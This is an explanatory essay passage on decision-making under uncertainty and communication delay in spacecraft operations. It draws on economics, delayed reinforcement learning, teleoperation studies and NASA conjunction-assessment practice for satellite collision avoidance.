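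This is easy to forget when reducing uncertainty becomes a goal in itself. In *Hypothesis-Driven Sensor Tasking for Space Domain Awareness*, Dagan, Becker and Sunberg (2025) simulated a ground team that tracks five satellites and notices that one may have changed its orbit. The team has 40 minutes to find out why, and every extra look at this satellite takes a sensor away from its routine schedule.

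The study compared two ways of rewarding the software that assigns the sensors. One rewarded any reduction in uncertainty about the cause. The other gave a single reward for committing to an explanation before the deadline, and the reward was larger if the software was more confident. With three possible explanations, the software changed the sensor schedule an average of 26 times under the uncertainty reward and 6.8 times under the commitment reward. Under the uncertainty reward, it also kept observing the satellite after the deadline, when the answer could no longer affect the decision.

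The fourfold difference depends partly on how the authors weighted the routine schedule against the investigation. They chose a separate weight for each reward after looking at the results.

A harder version of the simulation, with four possible explanations, shows that the timing of a measurement also matters. With the same weight as before, the software made about one extra observation and picked the right explanation in about 55% of runs. It usually observed early, when the explanations still predicted almost the same orbits. Giving the investigation a higher weight raised these figures to 8.6 observations and 65%. The simulation doesn't include a penalty for picking a wrong explanation, so it can't be used to judge whether the gain of ten percentage points was worth the extra observations.

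Spacecraft operators have the same difficulty with a slow fault. A pass in ten minutes may be useless if the temperature will barely have changed, while a pass in three hours may show a clear trend. The later pass may be worth waiting for even though *h* is higher.

### Keeping options open

Two economics papers made a more general case for delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area, where a mistake may be permanent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in a simple two-period form.

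Suppose developing a piece of land will bring either a gain of 30 or a loss of 20 in the second period, with equal chances, and leaving it alone brings zero. Building now brings an average second-period gain of 5, which is better than never building. But a planner who waits until the second period and learns which case is true can build only if it will bring a gain, which is worth 15 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 10 more, so the planner should build now only if building brings in more than 10 in the first period.

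In general, if θ stands for what the planner will learn, and B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, the value of keeping the choice open is

$$E[\max(B_0(\theta), B_1(\theta))] - \max(E[B_0(\theta)], E[B_1(\theta)])$$

where *E* means the average over everything the planner might learn. This is never negative, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it and do what looked best beforehand. Fisher emphasizes that the result does not depend on a dislike of risk. He also points out that the planner gains nothing by postponing the choice if there is nothing to learn. Henry's conclusion was that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

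This seems to favour waiting in the valve example, since the satellite cannot recover the fuel or observing time that the remedy uses. But the argument applies only when the delay is reversible, and an operator who waits may lose the satellite permanently. Pindyck describes the same conflict in environmental policy. Money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, while damage to a lake or the climate may be permanent, which favours acting. Which effect is stronger depends on the case.

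Fisher and Hanemann analyzed a case in which the danger comes from inaction. A lake receives pollution, and an authority can pay to control it. They call a period "critical" if the authority expects that acting later will never be worthwhile unless it acts then. In a critical period, the usual argument for flexibility supports action, because the authority can stop controlling the pollution if it later finds this unnecessary, whereas if it does nothing, whatever it learns later will come too late to use.

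The last command opportunity is much like a critical period. Fisher and Hanemann could not say in general whether the prospect of learning favours action or delay before such a period. They suspected that it usually favours action, at least for pollution, but left this to case studies. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the case for avoiding irreversible choices holds more widely than economists had recognized, including whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

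Operators who do the full calculation should not add a bonus for keeping options open, because the formula 4.6 + 16.2*h* already includes the benefit of reading the telemetry and then choosing the better response. It also includes the chance of losing the satellite while they wait. The 1974 argument is most useful as a warning to a team that has compared "fix it" with "leave it" and forgotten that it could decide later.

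### Tests and temporary measures

Operators often have an option between applying the full remedy now and doing nothing until the next pass.

Suppose *h* is 0.4. The expected loss is then 11.1 from waiting and 10 from the remedy, so the remedy is slightly better. But the operators may be able to close a second valve until the next pass. If closing it adds a loss of 2 and reduces *h* to 0.05, the total expected loss is 2 + 4.6 + 0.8, or 7.4. This is better than either original choice because closing the valve protects the satellite while the operators wait for the reading.

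This works only if the operators can undo the command. If the second valve has a 1 in 20 chance of never reopening, and that would mean a loss of 40, the temporary measure's expected loss rises by 2 and its advantage over the remedy almost disappears. Engineers also have to consider how the rest of the system will react, as Voyager 1's team found with its heater command.

The operators could also run a test during the current pass. If the test is as accurate as the next downlink and leaves time to send the remedy, the expected loss is 4.6 plus any loss from the test itself. Compared with sending the remedy immediately, the test is worth up to 5.4, however large *h* is. Testing is most useful when waiting is dangerous and the remedy itself causes a large loss.

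Commands can produce information too, as Fisher and Hanemann note about pollution controls. If the operators switch off the instrument beside the hot battery and the temperature drops, they learn something about the source of the heat. If they instead send a command that would fix any real fault, they may never find out whether there was one, and they will know no more about the sensor's false alarm rate the next time it gives a warning.

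Wang and colleagues found cases in which the controller should move just to get a better measurement. In one version of their model, measurements of the uncertain reward become more accurate as the controller approaches it. In one simulated run, the known reward looked slightly better after the first measurement, but the best plan was to head for the uncertain one and measure again. The second measurement showed that the uncertain reward was slightly better, and the controller took it.

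For comparison, another controller received the same measurements in a version of the task where accuracy did not depend on position. It began to drift towards the known reward. When the second measurement favoured the other reward, the difference was too small to justify turning back. A small first step can settle a decision by making the alternative harder to reach. Spacecraft operators should check for this before they send a "temporary" command that uses fuel or changes the orbit.

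These results come entirely from mathematics and simulation. The model's controller can also change direction at any time between measurements. In this respect it is closer to software on board the spacecraft than to a team on the ground, which has no control between passes.

### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Many spacecraft are one of a kind, and a fault may never have occurred before, so an engineer's estimate of a 20% chance of a real fault may be little more than an informed guess. A calculation based on that estimate may look more precise than it is.

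But the operators only need to know whether the figure is above or below the break-even point. The table below starts from the valve example with *h* at 0.1, where waiting costs 6.2 and acting now costs 10, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Acting now becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fault is real | 20% | above 34% |
| Chance that a real fault destroys the satellite before the next pass | 10% | above 33% |
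| Chance that the next pass fails altogether | 0% | above 27% |
| Loss from an untreated fault | 100 | above 200 |
| Cost of the remedy | 10 | below 5 |
| Chance that the downlink detects a real fault | 90% | below 67% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 10% | above 57% |

This kind of check is called sensitivity analysis. If the engineers' estimates of the probability of a real fault range from 5% to 30%, they don't need to resolve their disagreement, because every estimate leads to the same decision. If the estimates range from 10% to 60%, the decision depends on which is right, and the team should spend its remaining time narrowing that range. The false alarm rate deserves much less attention, since it would have to be nearly six times higher to change the decision.

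Changing one input at a time can give false confidence. If the chance of a real fault is 30% and the chance of early destruction is 20%, neither figure crosses its threshold alone, but together they raise the loss from waiting to 11.3, which makes acting now the better choice. The errors may well occur together, because an engineer who underestimates how likely a fault is may also underestimate how fast it develops. Teams should test a few plausible combinations, especially pessimistic ones.

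A break-even analysis also covers only the factors the team included. The example assumes that the command is harmless. If it instead had a 1% chance of destroying the satellite, the expected loss would rise by 1 for acting now but by only about 0.24 for waiting, because operators who wait send the command only about a quarter of the time. A risky command is therefore a reason to wait for confirmation, and a team that considers only the risk of the fault will intervene too readily.

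### Rare catastrophes

The other common objection is that people should not average a catastrophe with ordinary losses. With *h* at 0.1, the expected loss from waiting is 6.2, but any single mission will lose 0, 10 or 100. A company with hundreds of satellites can expect its losses to be near the average over time, but a team with one satellite may not survive the first bad result.

One reply is that the figure of 100 may be too low. If losing the satellite would end the programme and put the team out of work, the real loss may be 300, and the table shows that acting now is better for any loss above 200. This reply corrects the estimated loss without changing the method of calculation. It is less convincing when the loss is a crew's lives, because many people would refuse to put a number on those.

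Operators can instead set a limit on the probability of disaster and choose the cheapest option within that limit. In the example, waiting loses the satellite 3.8% of the time: 2% because the fault strikes before the pass and 1.8% because the downlink doesn't reveal it. A team that accepts a 5% risk can wait, but one that accepts only 1% has to send the remedy now, even though this costs more on average.

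Rommel and colleagues apply a limit of this kind to GRACE-FO. Their software first finds the plan with the highest expected reward, then calculates the probability that this plan will break a safety rule, such as keeping the satellites above 300 km. They report a nearly zero chance of falling below that altitude and a 95% chance of finishing above 425 km. But they also report an average final altitude of 410 km across their simulations, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% figure. The paper is better evidence that planners can do such a check than that these satellites are safe. Because the first step ignores the safety limit, the best plan may fail the check, and the paper doesn't cover what planners should do then.

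A stricter approach ignores probabilities and chooses the option with the least bad worst case. For the valve, the worst result is a loss of 10 if the operators act now and 100 if they wait, so they should act. This protects them from bad guesses about probability, but they would have to send the remedy even if the chance of a real fault were one in a million. Over years of minor warnings, a satellite run this way would do very little science. In the GRACE-FO study, the least favourable simulated future ends below 300 km, so a strict worst-case rule would reject a plan that the study considers almost perfectly safe.

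Worst-case rules also stop helping when the remedy itself could destroy the satellite. Acting and waiting then have the same worst case, so the rules give operators no reason to prefer either. Operators would probably ask which choice was more likely to lose the satellite, and to answer that they need probabilities again.

A milder rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the operators trust the downlink's error rates but refuse to guess whether the fault is real. If they act now and there is no fault, their regret is 10. If they wait and the fault is real, their average loss is 19 + 81*h*, compared with 10 for acting at once, so their regret is 9 + 81*h*. They should therefore wait only if *h* is below about 1.2%. At the 5% hourly risk used earlier, the next pass would have to be less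 than 15 minutes away, compared with nearly eight hours under the expected-loss calculation.

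## How should a decision allow for information that is already out of date?

In the valve example, operators could read telemetry and act on it immediately. With a long signal delay, they have to estimate what state the system will be in when a command takes effect. They can base this estimate on the last state they observed and the commands they have sent since.

Suppose a rover moves around a grid of 100 squares. At each step the operators tell it to go one square north, south, east or west, and the pictures they receive are three steps old. The latest picture shows the rover beside a rock, and since the rover took it, the operators have sent "east, east, north". If every move worked, the rover is now two squares east and one square north of where the picture shows it. If each move has a 10% chance of failing because the wheels slip, the probability that the rover is there is 0.9³, or about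 73%.

The picture alone is not enough to plan the next move. A team that had sent the commands "west, west, south" would see the same picture but should probably choose a different next command. The picture therefore cannot serve as the state in a Markov decision process (MDP).

The standard solution is to count the unseen commands as part of the state. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Pierre Liotet's doctoral dissertation, traces the proofs that this works to 1987 and 1992. If *s* is the last observed state and the delay is Δ steps, the new state is

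$$(s, a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_\Delta)$$

where the *a*'s are the commands whose results the operators have not yet seen. Planners can then work backwards from the end of the mission, as they would with no delay.

But the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With a three-step delay, the rover's 100 possible positions and four possible commands at each step give up to 100 × 4³ = 6,400 states. With a ten-step delay, there would be up to about 105 million.

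The calculation is the same if the pictures are current but each command takes three steps to arrive. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) notes that constant delays in observing and in acting are equivalent. The operators can't change the three moves, whether the rover has already made them or has yet to make them. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes how the system carries out the oldest waiting command at each step, while the operators' new command joins the end of the queue and has no effect on the next result.

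Operators can avoid considering most of these combinations if the system is predictable. If the rover's wheels never slipped, operators could calculate its present square exactly and plan from there, with only 100 states to consider. When moves can fail, they can still plan from the most likely square, but this ignores the other squares the rover could be in. A 73% chance that the rover is where they expect may be enough for taking a photograph, but not for driving beside a cliff.

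The method also assumes that the operators know which commands arrived and what the system did on its own. If the rover's software stops it in front of obstacles, the model has to include that software. If commands can get lost, the operators have to consider several possible lists of received commands, as the German planners did when they counted the possible histories of their uploads.

### Late and missing measurements

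Delays often vary, so readings can arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the reading from step 1 arrives at step 3, the reading from step 3 at step 4, and the reading from step 2 at step 5. The controller then uses the readings in their original order.

A reading that arrives after a newer one can still be useful, because telemetry rarely shows the complete state of the system. For example, a late temperature reading may show, together with other readings, that a battery is heating faster and faster, which the newest reading cannot show by itself. If each reading did show the complete state, the late one would be useless, because the newer one would already contain everything that mattered.

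A cautious controller could treat every reading as if it had taken the longest possible time to arrive. This turns a random delay into a constant one, but the controller has to ignore fresher readings and consider more combinations. If the rover's pictures were sometimes five steps late, there would be 102,400 combinations.

When a reading never arrives, the operators can still start from the last state they observed, but the list of commands since then gets longer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) points out that the larger problem is easier than its size suggests, because each combination can lead to only a few others. In the rover example, once the operators have chosen a command, only two of the 6,400 combinations can come next, depending on whether the oldest move succeeded or the wheels slipped.

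Engineers often estimate quantities such as position or temperature with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In 2004 Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues worked out how randomly missing measurements affect the filter's accuracy. Missing measurements are most dangerous in an unstable system, where a small error grows by itself.

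Suppose an error grows by a factor of *a* at each step without a measurement, and each measurement has a probability λ of arriving. The chance of losing *n* measurements in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ, and during that time the squared error grows by a factor of *a*²ⁿ. Long gaps become rarer as *n* increases, but the errors they cause become larger. The average squared error stays limited only if the first effect is stronger, which requires

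$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

If the error grows by 20% per step, more than about 31% of the measurements have to arrive, and if it doubles, more than 75% do. Below that rate, the average squared error grows without bound, even though every measurement that arrives reduces the error. The formula for the minimum rate is exact for a single quantity, and Sinopoli and colleagues gave upper and lower limits on it for more complicated systems.

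Contact windows are less troublesome than random losses in one respect, because a schedule limits how long each gap can be. But the information may still become too inaccurate to be useful. If the error grows by 20% an hour, it will be about 15 times larger after 15 hours of silence. If a satellite has one pass every 15 hours and passes sometimes fail at random, more than 99.6% of them must succeed, by the same formula. In practice the error wouldn't grow forever, since the battery would fail or the satellite would drift out of the antenna's view first.

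### Why the newest data may not be the most useful

Engineers measure how out of date a decision-maker's data are by the age of information, which is the time since the system took the newest reading that has arrived. If the system took that reading at time *S*, the age at time *t* is

$$\Delta(t) = t - S$$

For the satellite with the overheating battery, the age of the information is close to zero during a pass and reaches ten hours just before the next one. For a Mars rover, it is always at least the one-way light time.

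On a real link with limited capacity, constant sampling could cause readings to queue and be old when they arrive. Most earlier models of delayed decisions nonetheless assume that the system measures and transmits its state at every step.

*From Freshness to Effectiveness* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of when to sample as part of the decision. In its model, a remote controller receives a reading after a random delay, chooses an action and keeps to it until the next reading arrives. The system can wait before taking each new sample, and its average sampling rate is limited. The method searches for the combination of waiting times and actions with the lowest average penalty.

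Earlier research found that it is sometimes better to wait before sampling. Suppose a link can carry one message at a time and the last one arrived within seconds. A new sample taken immediately would contain almost nothing new, but if it took an hour to deliver, the link could not carry news of an important change during that hour. Li and colleagues also derived a sampling frequency above which further samples do not improve the decisions.

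An older reading can be more useful than a newer one. Li and colleagues describe work by Shisher and co-authors, who found that predictions do not always get worse as data get older if the latest reading leaves out something that affects what happens next. For example, a satellite's temperature rises in sunlight and falls in the Earth's shadow, so on a 95-minute orbit, a reading from exactly one orbit ago may predict the present temperature better than one from half an orbit ago. The advantage disappears if the operators also account for where the satellite is in its orbit.

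The same choice comes up when a pass is too short to send all the stored telemetry. An operator who already knows that a battery is hot may learn more from a detailed record of the minute when it began to warm up than from another reading of its present temperature.

Operators can measure the age of their data with a clock, but to calculate how useful the data are, they need a model of the system and of the harm each mistake would do. Li and colleagues tested their method only in simulations. The method will probably be hardest to use during an unfamiliar fault, when the system no longer behaves as the model predicts.

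### Moving and waiting

People who control a machine through a delay tend to make a movement, stop until they can see its result, and then make the next one. In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied operators who used a mechanical hand but saw its movements late. Sheridan and Ferrell, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much longer a simple task took with the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move and wait" strategy spontaneously.

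This made the completion time easy to predict. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without a delay and requires five waits. With a three-second delay it should take about 35 seconds, plus a little for reaction time.

Ferrell's mechanical hand could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move much like a human arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, while a pair of linked video recorders delayed their view by 3.5 seconds. Moving and waiting still worked, and completion time still rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay most affected the final positioning, which required the most precision. Three people are too few to show how much operators differ, but people also paused in a later study of remote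 surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, and the experimenters had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop them.

The strategy becomes very slow over longer distances. A task with 12 waits takes 42 seconds longer with a 3.5-second delay and eight hours longer with a 40-minute round-trip delay to Mars. If the operators can see a result and respond only twice a day, the task takes six days longer. The strategy also works only if nothing important changes during the wait. That is a safe assumption for a wooden block, but a faulty battery may keep heating up while the operators wait.

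Delay quickly makes control worse when the machine keeps moving. In experiments at Stanford University in 1961 and 1962, Adams had people steer a robot vehicle along a course at less than 2 mph. With no delay they stayed on target 98% of the time. This fell to 85% with a delay of half a second, 55% with one second and 25% with two.

### Showing operators a prediction

A predictive display shows operators where the machine should be once it has responded to the commands they have already sent. *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) reports a Stanford test of one in which 30 people each drove a simulated lunar vehicle. The steering responded 2.6 seconds late, roughly the round-trip delay to the Moon. A computer added up the steering commands from the last 2.6 seconds and marked the vehicle's predicted position on the screen. In effect, it did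 the calculation from the rover example for the driver.

Each person drove at four speeds over four kinds of terrain, with no delay, with the delay alone, and with the delay and the marker. The marker reduced steering errors in all 16 combinations of speed and terrain. On flat ground at 5 mph, drivers typically strayed about 11 times as far from the middle of the road with the delay as without it. The marker reduced this to about seven times.

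An earlier field test by Braisted suggested that drivers with a predictor could do nearly as well as drivers with no delay. In the later results, however, drivers with the marker still strayed two to ten times as far as they did with no delay, depending on speed and terrain.

Most of the drivers also thought the marker gave them little or no help, although their results showed otherwise. Leslie and colleagues suggest that it may have frustrated them, because they were supposed to keep it on the road and often couldn't. The marker was also imperfect because its calculation left out the vehicle's roll and pitch. The experimenters did not check how much each driver used it, and drivers could see far enough ahead to plan without it.

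A more serious weakness of prediction, for operators deciding whether to intervene, is that the display usually assumes the machine is working normally. If a wheel has jammed, the marker will keep moving along the road until telemetry shows that the vehicle has stopped. Operators can still treat a growing gap between the predicted and reported positions as a sign that something is wrong.

### Crews that cannot get a quick answer

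*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes NASA's 2012 test of longer delays. Four crews of four people worked through a simulated two-hour period of a space mission in a mock-up habitat. Each commander was an astronaut with flight experience, and the other crew members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. A ground team at eight consoles supported them over a link with a one-way delay of between 1.2 and 300 seconds. Some runs were routine, while others included equipment failures or a medical emergency.

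The crews first worked much as astronauts do on the International Space Station, with voice contact and static copies of their procedures. They then repeated the runs with text messages, software that diagnosed electrical faults, and electronic procedures that showed the ground team which step the crew had reached. The researchers analyzed 20 runs with delays of 50 or 300 seconds, five for each combination of delay and equipment. They left out the runs with shorter delays because differences in training could have affected those results.

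On average, crews completed only about one fewer of their scheduled activities with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay. But without the new tools, their average workload rating rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale. Some crew members said they had started other tasks while waiting for an answer and then had to remember where they had left off. With the new tools, the longer delay did not significantly change the crews' workload, and both the crews and the busiest ground controllers found it easier to coordinate.

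The crews always used the old methods first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The tools also created work for the ground team, because controllers who could see more of what the crew was doing spent more time watching it. One crew member said that the diagnostic software had recommended a procedure, and that by the time the ground confirmed it, the crew member had already finished it.

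Other NASA tests restricted the contact schedule. In *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*, Rader, Reagan and colleagues summarize a 14-day mission in an undersea habitat off Florida. The crew had no communication delay for half of the mission, and a 20-minute one-way delay with only two contacts a day for the other half. Across more than 340 measured tasks, the two halves differed little in how many tasks the crew finished or how long each one took. The crew presumably needed little help with planned work of this kind.

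A 2009 desert test with a prototype lunar rover came closer to the contact pattern of a low-orbit satellite. A two-person crew had continuous contact for six days, then alternated between eight hours of contact and four hours of silence. Unplanned communication failures prevented a proper comparison of the two arrangements.

On another undersea mission, the crew completed all its normal activities with a 50-second delay. But when the organizers simulated two emergencies with delays of five and ten minutes, communication between the crew and the ground largely broke down.

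Parisi and colleagues found in 2023 that few studies of communication delay had included faults as urgent and complicated as those on real missions. They warn against assuming that good results in routine tests will carry over to a crisis. Few of the NASA tests varied the command windows directly, and they mainly measured completed tasks, workload and communication. These measures don't show whether a supervisor intervened too early or too late.

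In a direct test, experimenters could give supervisors the same telemetry at different times before the next contact window and compare their choices with the best policy from a wait-or-act calculation. They would also need to include harmless warnings, because otherwise a supervisor who always intervened would get a perfect score.

### What space-robotics experts worry about

The best way to handle old information may be to leave the decision to the machine, which has newer data. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals in November 2023 about when this makes sense for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. Each worked at a different company, and most were in management. The interviews took 30 minutes to an hour, and one author sorted the answers into themes.

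Several participants worried more about hasty operators than about the software. They feared that someone under pressure would waste propellant, increase the danger to the spacecraft or leave the autonomous system unable to continue. One did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire". But the participants thought that people were better at understanding an unfamiliar situation as a whole, and most expected human supervision to continue.

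One company let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust in the system, even though an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. For example, if a robot has just caught a tumbling satellite, an abort command based on a picture from before the capture could make it let go. When the command arrived, the software would have to check whether stopping was still safe.

These are the opinions of five people, and the study did not measure how often human interventions helped or did harm. Some participants also develop autonomous systems, which may have influenced their views. One of them said designers should ask whether the human or the machine will have more information at each point, and whether a human intervention could stop the machine from continuing on its own.

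## How do satellite operators decide whether to avoid a predicted collision?

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Operators usually know days ahead when the objects will be nearest, but not how close they will come. Each new round of tracking improves the estimate, but waiting for it leaves less time to move out of the way.

Suppose the satellite in the scheduling example is in trouble at 20:00 on a Friday because it is due to pass close to a piece of debris. A small burn at any time up to 17:00 can move it to safety. As before, the last useful contact is at 09:50, and operators must decide by 05:50. The first warning arrives a week earlier.

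### The first warning

The US Space Force uses radars and telescopes to track objects larger than about 10 cm in low orbits. Up to three times a day, one of its squadrons compares the predicted paths of active satellites with those of everything else in its catalogue. The software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along a satellite's path and lists every object that enters it. The satellite's operators then receive a conjunction data message, which gives the time of closest approach, the predicted distance between the objects at that time and the uncertainty in their positions.

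The latest edition of NASA's collision avoidance handbook (NASA, 2026) describes this process. The squadron reports close approaches but does not judge how dangerous they are. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center assesses the danger for the agency's robotic missions, while other operators have to assess it themselves or hire a company.

The prediction may already be old when it reaches the operator. In NASA's example, an operator submits a satellite's predicted path at noon, based on its position at midnight. If screening takes 8 hours and analysis another 2, the prediction is 22 hours old before anyone can act on it.

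The squadron can request more frequent tracking of an object whose orbit is poorly known, but most of its sensors are also used for other work, and military needs come first. Bad weather or an equipment fault can also prevent a measurement. This is one reason NASA asks operators of low-orbit satellites to submit their planned paths seven days ahead.

### From a distance to a probability

Analysts calculate the probability of a collision because the predicted distance between two objects is not enough to judge the risk. A predicted distance of 200 m is much more worrying if the typical error is 100 m than if it is 10 m. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) explains the usual method, which researchers developed for the Space Shuttle by 1992.

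The objects normally pass each other so fast that analysts can treat their paths as straight lines. They need to consider only the plane at right angles to the relative motion. In this plane they draw a circle with a radius equal to the combined radius of the two objects. The collision probability is the chance that the true separation falls inside the circle. If the circle is small and the uncertainty is the same in every direction, the probability is approximately

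$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where *R* is the combined radius, *d* the predicted distance and σ the typical error in each direction.

In the example, let *R* be 10 m and suppose that the predicted distance stays at 200 m while tracking reduces the error.

| Time of the update | Typical error | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, a week before | 2 km | 1 in 80,000 |
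| Sunday | 1 km | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tuesday | 500 m | 1 in 5,400 |
| Friday, 05:00 | 100 m | 1 in 1,500 |
| Friday, 12:00 | 50 m | 1 in 150,000 |

Hejduk and colleagues say the same rise and sudden fall is typical of real conjunctions, although the figures are less orderly because the predicted distance also changes with each update. If the objects were going to collide, the probability would keep rising towards 1.

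### How high is too high?

NASA recommends a manoeuvre if the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000 at the "maneuver commitment point", the last moment the operators can still decide in time. In the example, this is 05:50 on the final Friday. The probability passes 1 in 10,000 by Tuesday, but the team does not have to act then.

When the probability of a collision is exactly 1 in 10,000, an average of 9,999 out of 10,000 avoidance manoeuvres are unnecessary. By the break-even rule from the valve example, manoeuvring is still reasonable if a collision is at least 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. This ratio is exactly 10,000 if the satellite is worth €200 million and the manoeuvre costs €20,000 in fuel, staff time and lost observations. A collision can also scatter debris that endangers other satellites for years, which is a reason to set a lower threshold.

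The usual threshold for manoeuvring, a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, is partly a convention. NASA defends it as a workable balance between safety and disruption that is widely accepted in the industry, and suggests 1 in 100,000 for more cautious operators. For operators facing more close approaches than they can handle, NASA suggests they could accept risks up to 1 in 1,000 where a collision would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. ESA has generally used about 1 in 10,000 for its own missions. SpaceX has told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre at 1 in 100,000 or lower.

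The values that operators compare with the threshold are less exact than the threshold itself. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the US Department of Defense can calculate different values for the same close approach because they use different data. One value could be above the threshold and the other below it, even though neither is wrong.

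A team that decides to move its satellite has to choose a safe new path. NASA recommends reducing the probability of collision to about 1 in 300,000, because further reductions do little for the satellite's lifetime risk. The team should also have the new path screened against the whole catalogue, in case it brings the satellite close to another object. If the predicted collision is with a working satellite, its operators may also be planning a manoeuvre, and the two manoeuvres together could cause a collision. The two teams therefore have to agree on which satellite will move, and the other then keeps to its published path.

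### When a low probability reflects poor tracking

The first and last probabilities in the table are both below NASA's threshold. A week before the final Friday, the debris could be almost anywhere within a few kilometres, so the chance that it will be in any particular spot is small. By noon on that Friday, the tracking is good enough to show that the debris will almost certainly miss.

Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. The cars are not next to each other if somebody has seen them at opposite ends. If nobody knows where they are, they are still probably apart, but only because there are so many other spaces, and better information could easily show that they are side by side.

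Analysts call this effect dilution. For a given distance, the formula above reaches its highest value when the error is about 70% of the distance:

$$P_{max} \approx \frac{R^2}{e\,d^2}$$

where *e* is about 2.72. For the satellite in the example, this is about 1 in 1,100. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* describes how its commercial warning service reports a maximum of this kind next to the ordinary probability when the uncertainty is high.

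Operators who applied the 1 in 10,000 threshold to the maximum probability would be much more cautious. In the example, they would want to move as soon as they received the first warning. They would also want to move for every other poorly tracked object of this size predicted to pass within about 600 m.

Hejduk and colleagues studied two of the main proposals for treating diluted probabilities more cautiously and found that both would add considerably to operators' work. They recommend treating a low probability the same way whether or not it is diluted. A manoeuvre interrupts the mission and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks, so in their view operators need positive evidence of danger before ordering one. Other researchers think that dilution makes the probability unfit for deciding whether to manoeuvre.

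If the stated errors are correct, about 1 in 80,000 conjunctions like the one in the first warning will end in a collision, however poor the tracking is. This is a fair estimate of the risk, though it does not show that the satellite is safe. Operators therefore have a strong reason to ask for more tracking but only a weak reason to move the satellite. The disagreement matters most if the debris is still poorly tracked at the deadline. NASA advises operators to check first whether the data are good enough to act on, because a manoeuvre based on a bad prediction can increase the danger.

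### Moving early or moving late

A small burn along the direction of travel changes how long the satellite takes to go round the Earth, so it gradually moves ahead of or behind its original position. The distance it drifts is approximately

$$s \approx 3vt$$

where *v* is the change in speed and *t* the time since the burn. To drift 2 km, a satellite has to change its speed by about 1 mm/s if it burns a week ahead, 8 mm/s a day ahead and 62 mm/s three hours ahead.

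The real difference is smaller because an early manoeuvre has to allow for a larger error. To reach NASA's goal of 1 in 300,000 on Tuesday, the team in the example would have to increase the predicted distance to about 1.4 km. With Friday morning's better tracking, 380 m is enough. If the drift adds directly to the distance, the satellite needs a speed change of 1.6 mm/s on Tuesday, 1.7 mm/s just after Friday's 09:50 pass and 5.7 mm/s at 17:00. Waiting until Friday morning therefore uses hardly any extra fuel, but waiting until 17:00 more than triples the fuel needed.

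NASA describes the same trade-off but offers no general rule. Most conjunctions become harmless before closest approach, so operators who wait can often cancel the manoeuvre, but if they still need it, it will be larger and more disruptive. Whether to wait often depends on whether enough staff will be available later. According to *Astroscale's Activities on Late collision Avoidance and the CREAM 2 Programme* (2022), operators usually start preparing a manoeuvre two to three days before closest approach.

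At 05:50 on Friday, the team's latest estimate of the collision probability is 1 in 1,500, nearly seven times the threshold, so it orders the manoeuvre. The noon update shows that the satellite would have been safe without it. The team made the right decision with the information it had. The new tracking data could have prevented the manoeuvre, but it arrived while the satellite was out of contact, eight hours before the closest approach and five hours before the last possible burn.

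### Two limits instead of one

A single threshold lets operators control either how often they raise false alarms or how often they miss real collisions, but not both. Carpenter and Markley, in *Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Space Object Conjunction Assessment*, propose two limits instead. Operators manoeuvre if the result is above the upper limit, dismiss the warning if it is below the lower one, and seek another observation if it falls in between. The method adapts the sequential test designed by the statistician Abraham Wald.

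Let *P*₀ be the prior probability of collision for this kind of conjunction, before anyone has tracked the objects for this particular encounter, and let *P*ₖ be the probability after *k* observations. Wald's test uses the likelihood ratio Λₖ, which is the probability of these observations if the conjunction is safe, divided by their probability if it is not.

By Bayes' rule, the present odds that the conjunction is safe equal the prior odds that it is safe, multiplied by Λₖ. Rearranging this gives

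$$\Lambda_k = \frac{P_0/(1-P_0)}{P_k/(1-P_k)}$$

which is the prior odds of a collision divided by the present odds. Operators already calculate *P*ₖ, so the test needs almost no new calculation.

The two limits depend on the error rates that the operators are willing to accept. If α is the target false-alarm rate and β the target missed-detection rate, they dismiss the warning when Λₖ reaches *A* and manoeuvre when it falls to *B*, where

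$$A = \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad B = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

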